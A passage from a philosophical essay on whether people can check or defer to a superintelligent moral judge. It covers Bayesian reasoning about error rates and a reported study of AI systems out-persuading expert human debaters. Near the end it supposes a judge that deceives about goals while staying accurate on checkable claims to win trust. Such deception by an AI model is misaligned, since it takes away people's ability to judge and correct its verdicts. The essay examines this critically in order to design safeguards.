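McGrath does not conclude that there are no moral experts or that deferring to one would be wrong in principle. In a review of her book *Moral Knowledge*, Phillips (2020) quotes her working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge. McGrath also distinguishes pure from impure moral deference. A student who believes a history lecturer about which Nazi was the worst defers impurely, because he relies on the lecturer's knowledge of what each of them did. Deference is pure when a man who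 knows as much about farming as his wife, and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, becomes a vegetarian because she says eating meat is wrong, since he relies only on her moral judgment.

Much of a superintelligence's advantage over people could be like the history lecturer's. If it condemns a woman's goal because it foresees consequences she missed, she can check how often its forecasts have come true. If she accepts all its forecasts and it still condemns her goal, she can defer only in the way the husband does.

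### An error rate that nobody can measure

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her goal is defective, and she knows that the judge condemns 90 per cent of defective goals. To decide how much the verdict should change her mind, she also needs to know how often the judge condemns sound goals. In the table, 20 of every 100 goals like hers are defective, and the judge condemns 18 of them.

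| Share of sound goals that the judge condemns | Sound goals condemned, out of 80 | All goals condemned, out of 100 | Chance that a condemned goal is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 26 | 69% |
| 30% | 24 | 42 | 43% |
| 60% | 48 | 66 | 27% |
| 90% | 72 | 90 | 20% |

In the first row, she should conclude that her goal is probably defective. In the third, she should worry only slightly more than before, and in the last, the verdict should not change her view. The same verdict from a second judge with the error rates in the third row would raise the probability from 27 to 36 per cent if its errors were independent of the first judge's, but a copy of the first judge would leave it at 27.

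If the judge inspected bridges, engineers could measure its false alarm rate by testing some of the bridges it condemned. Measuring that rate for goals would require a set of goals already known to be sound, and people disagree about which goals are sound. The 90 per cent figure has the same problem, because it requires a set of goals known to be defective.

Counting how often the judge condemns goals would not help her much. Suppose it condemns 66 out of 100. This fits the third row, in which most of its condemnations are mistakes. It fits just as well with a case in which 70 of the goals are defective and the judge condemns 63 of those and 3 of the 30 sound ones, so that a condemned goal has a 95 per cent chance of being defective. To tell these cases apart, she would have to know how many human goals are defective, which is what she hoped to learn from the judge.

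### Replies to McGrath

McGrath once defended a stronger claim, that on hotly contested moral questions we have no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than in ourselves. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replied that the key premise of her argument was poorly supported and probably false. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, shows what could follow if we also give equal weight to the opinions of equally credible people. Sherman tentatively thinks that human cloning is not inherently wrong, but a poll found that a large majority of Americans disagreed. Under these two claims, he would have to become highly confident that it is inherently wrong. If past people's opinions counted equally, he might also have to reconsider his view that slavery is wrong.

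McGrath conceded to King that abolitionists had good reason to think they were better placed to judge slavery than their opponents, because financial interests had probably distorted the opponents' moral judgment. As Sherman notes, nobody has an independent check showing that money distorts *moral* judgment, but we know it distorts other judgments and can reasonably expect the same here.

Sherman extends this method to other faults. Someone who refuses to consider that she might be wrong will never correct her mistakes. People also tend to resist new moral ideas for a generation or more, even ones that nearly everybody later accepts. Sherman counts such a fault against an opponent only if most people who have considered it agree that it is a fault, the opponent would probably have to admit this on reflection, and we can explain why he hasn't noticed it in himself. He applies the test to his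 own side too. He has heard moving sermons in favour of same-sex marriage, which he supports, but he doesn't claim that hearing them made him a better judge.

This is the best reply to McGrath, because it gives people a way to compare moral judges without first agreeing about morality. A superintelligence might do very well in such a comparison, since it could know the relevant facts, reason without fallacies and have no money in the slave trade. A woman would be right to take it more seriously than a judge who failed on those counts. But two judges can be free of every known fault and still disagree. Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath about Singer's criteria for moral expertise, which include logical skill, knowledge of ethical theories and time to reflect. She answered that an attentive undergraduate could meet them, and that the professors who meet them most fully disagree about all kinds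 of moral questions.

The method also works less well when the judge is far more capable than the person assessing it. We can often recognise dogmatism in a neighbour by giving him a good objection and watching him ignore it. But if a superintelligence dismisses our objection, we may not be able to tell whether it is being dogmatic or has seen a flaw that we can't see.

McGrath suggests that a track record can also be evidence. Suppose that you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and that after more thought and experience I have usually come to agree with you. I then have some reason to think that you are right about the questions on which we still disagree. The same reasoning can apply to whole traditions. Among utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals, and John Stuart Mill about women. When Pierson and Gibert asked whether this supports what utilitarians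 now say about the importance of future people, McGrath said that, in fairness to utilitarians, it did, though she had already said that we would have to compare the records of Kantians and others.

This record depends on our own moral judgment, since we count Bentham as right because we now agree with him. But it is still some evidence, because he stated his view before most people shared it, and they might never have come to share it. A superintelligence could build a similar record by writing down its moral disagreements with a person, leaving her alone for ten years, and then seeing whether she came to agree. The record would be worth far less if the superintelligence spent those years arguing with her.

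*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation of why the vegetarian husband seems odd. He and his wife know the same facts and can think about them equally well, and it is strange to defer to an equal about anything. If this explanation is right, people may have less reason to be suspicious of deferring to a superintelligence, which is not their equal. But this removes only one objection to deference, because people would still need evidence that the superintelligence is also better at deciding which ends matter more.

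McGrath also says the contrast with weather forecasting is one of degree. Unjust policies tend to have bad effects, for example, so social unrest is some evidence of injustice. A person likewise gets some feedback about her goals from how her life goes, and she can often separate the parts of a verdict that this feedback can test from the parts it can't.

### Taking the verdict apart

Suppose a judge tells a woman to stop trying to save the restaurant she inherited from her father. It says that the restaurant will run out of money within two years, and that she claims to put her children first but works six evenings a week. It predicts that if she carries on, she will regret it in ten years. It also says that time with one's children matters more than keeping a family business alive.

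She can check the claim about money by showing the accounts to an accountant who has never dealt with the judge. If the forecast depends on something too complicated for the accountant, she can find out how many of the judge's earlier forecasts about restaurants were right.

An inconsistency can be hard to find but easy to check once someone has pointed it out. Few people could work out in their heads which two numbers multiply to make 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 and 97 do. The professor with circular preferences may never have noticed the circle, but he can go through the dean's offers one by one and see that he would accept each. The woman can count the evenings in her diary. She should also check whether the judge has described her aims correctly. By "putting the children first" she may mean that she would close the restaurant at once if one of them fell ill, which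 is consistent with working most evenings. If the conflict is real, she still has to decide which aim to give up.

Like the eclipse in Goldman's example, the prediction of regret can't be checked now, but she will know in ten years whether it was right. She has to decide before then, but she can ask whether the judge has made similar predictions about other people and how those turned out. That record would be incomplete, because nobody who closed a restaurant can say whether she would have regretted keeping it, and some people would have regretted either choice. The judge might also cause the regret by reminding her every week of what she is missing. Treating regret as a sign of a mistake is also a normative assumption.

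She can also test how well the judge knows her by asking it to predict her choices before she makes them, much as the robot in the study of obedience tested its model on a person's first ten orders. If its predictions are often wrong, she should doubt its account of what she wants. If they are right, she learns less, because several accounts of her goals could lead to the same predictions.

She has no comparable test for the claim that children matter more than a family business. She can't check it in an account book, and in ten years she will have only her own later opinion to compare it with. A good record on the other claims gives her some reason to listen, because it shows that the judge is competent and tells the truth when someone could catch it lying. But forecasting bankruptcies and judging which goals matter more may require different abilities. A judge that wanted to mislead her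 about goals would also have a strong motive to be accurate about everything she could check.

The judge can reduce this problem by telling her how its verdict depends on the weights. For example, Metzinger's system could report that a life with 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering has a negative balance only if a unit of suffering counts more than 2.5 times as much as a unit of happiness. Anyone who accepted the two measurements could confirm this by dividing 100 by 40, then choose the weight herself. Similarly, the judge could tell the woman that she should close the restaurant if an evening at home is worth at least twice as much to her as an evening at work, and she could accept this without deferring to the judge about what matters.

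### Is being persuaded a check?

The woman might let the judge argue its case and see whether she agrees. This seems to respect her judgment better than deference does, since she follows the reasons herself. But it works as a check only if the judge would find it harder to persuade her of a false verdict than a true one.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive current AI systems are in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about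 something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue for most persuasively, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

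| Human persuaders | Paid research and live practice | Increase in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

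No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of humans. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

The AI argued for whichever proposal it was given, so participants who came to agree with it learned nothing about what an impartial judge would have concluded, however convincing they found the conversation. The scores measure how much participants' views changed, but not whether those views became more accurate.

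The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People may have responded sensibly to being given more reasons, or they may have received more claims than they had time to check. Someone testing a judge's arguments should probably make the judge write briefly and slowly, though coached debaters working at that pace still shifted people's views by nearly ten points.

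These were short conversations about public policy, and people may hold their final goals more firmly than their policy opinions. But a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than the systems in the experiments, and it could talk to someone for years.

The calculation for verdicts also applies to persuasion. The better a judge is at persuading the woman whether or not its claim is true, the less she learns from being persuaded. Suppose she again starts with a 20 per cent chance that her goal is defective, and the judge could persuade her of this 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 85 per cent of the time when it was false. Being persuaded should then raise her estimate only to 21 per cent.

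A person checking the verdict could estimate how persuasive the AI judge is by asking it to argue the opposite case on another day. If both cases convince her, she should give no weight to having been convinced the first time. If only one does, that is some evidence for it, provided the judge tried equally hard on both sides. She can't be sure that it did, so she would do better to have a rival developer's system argue the opposite case, and then check the claims on which the two systems disagree.
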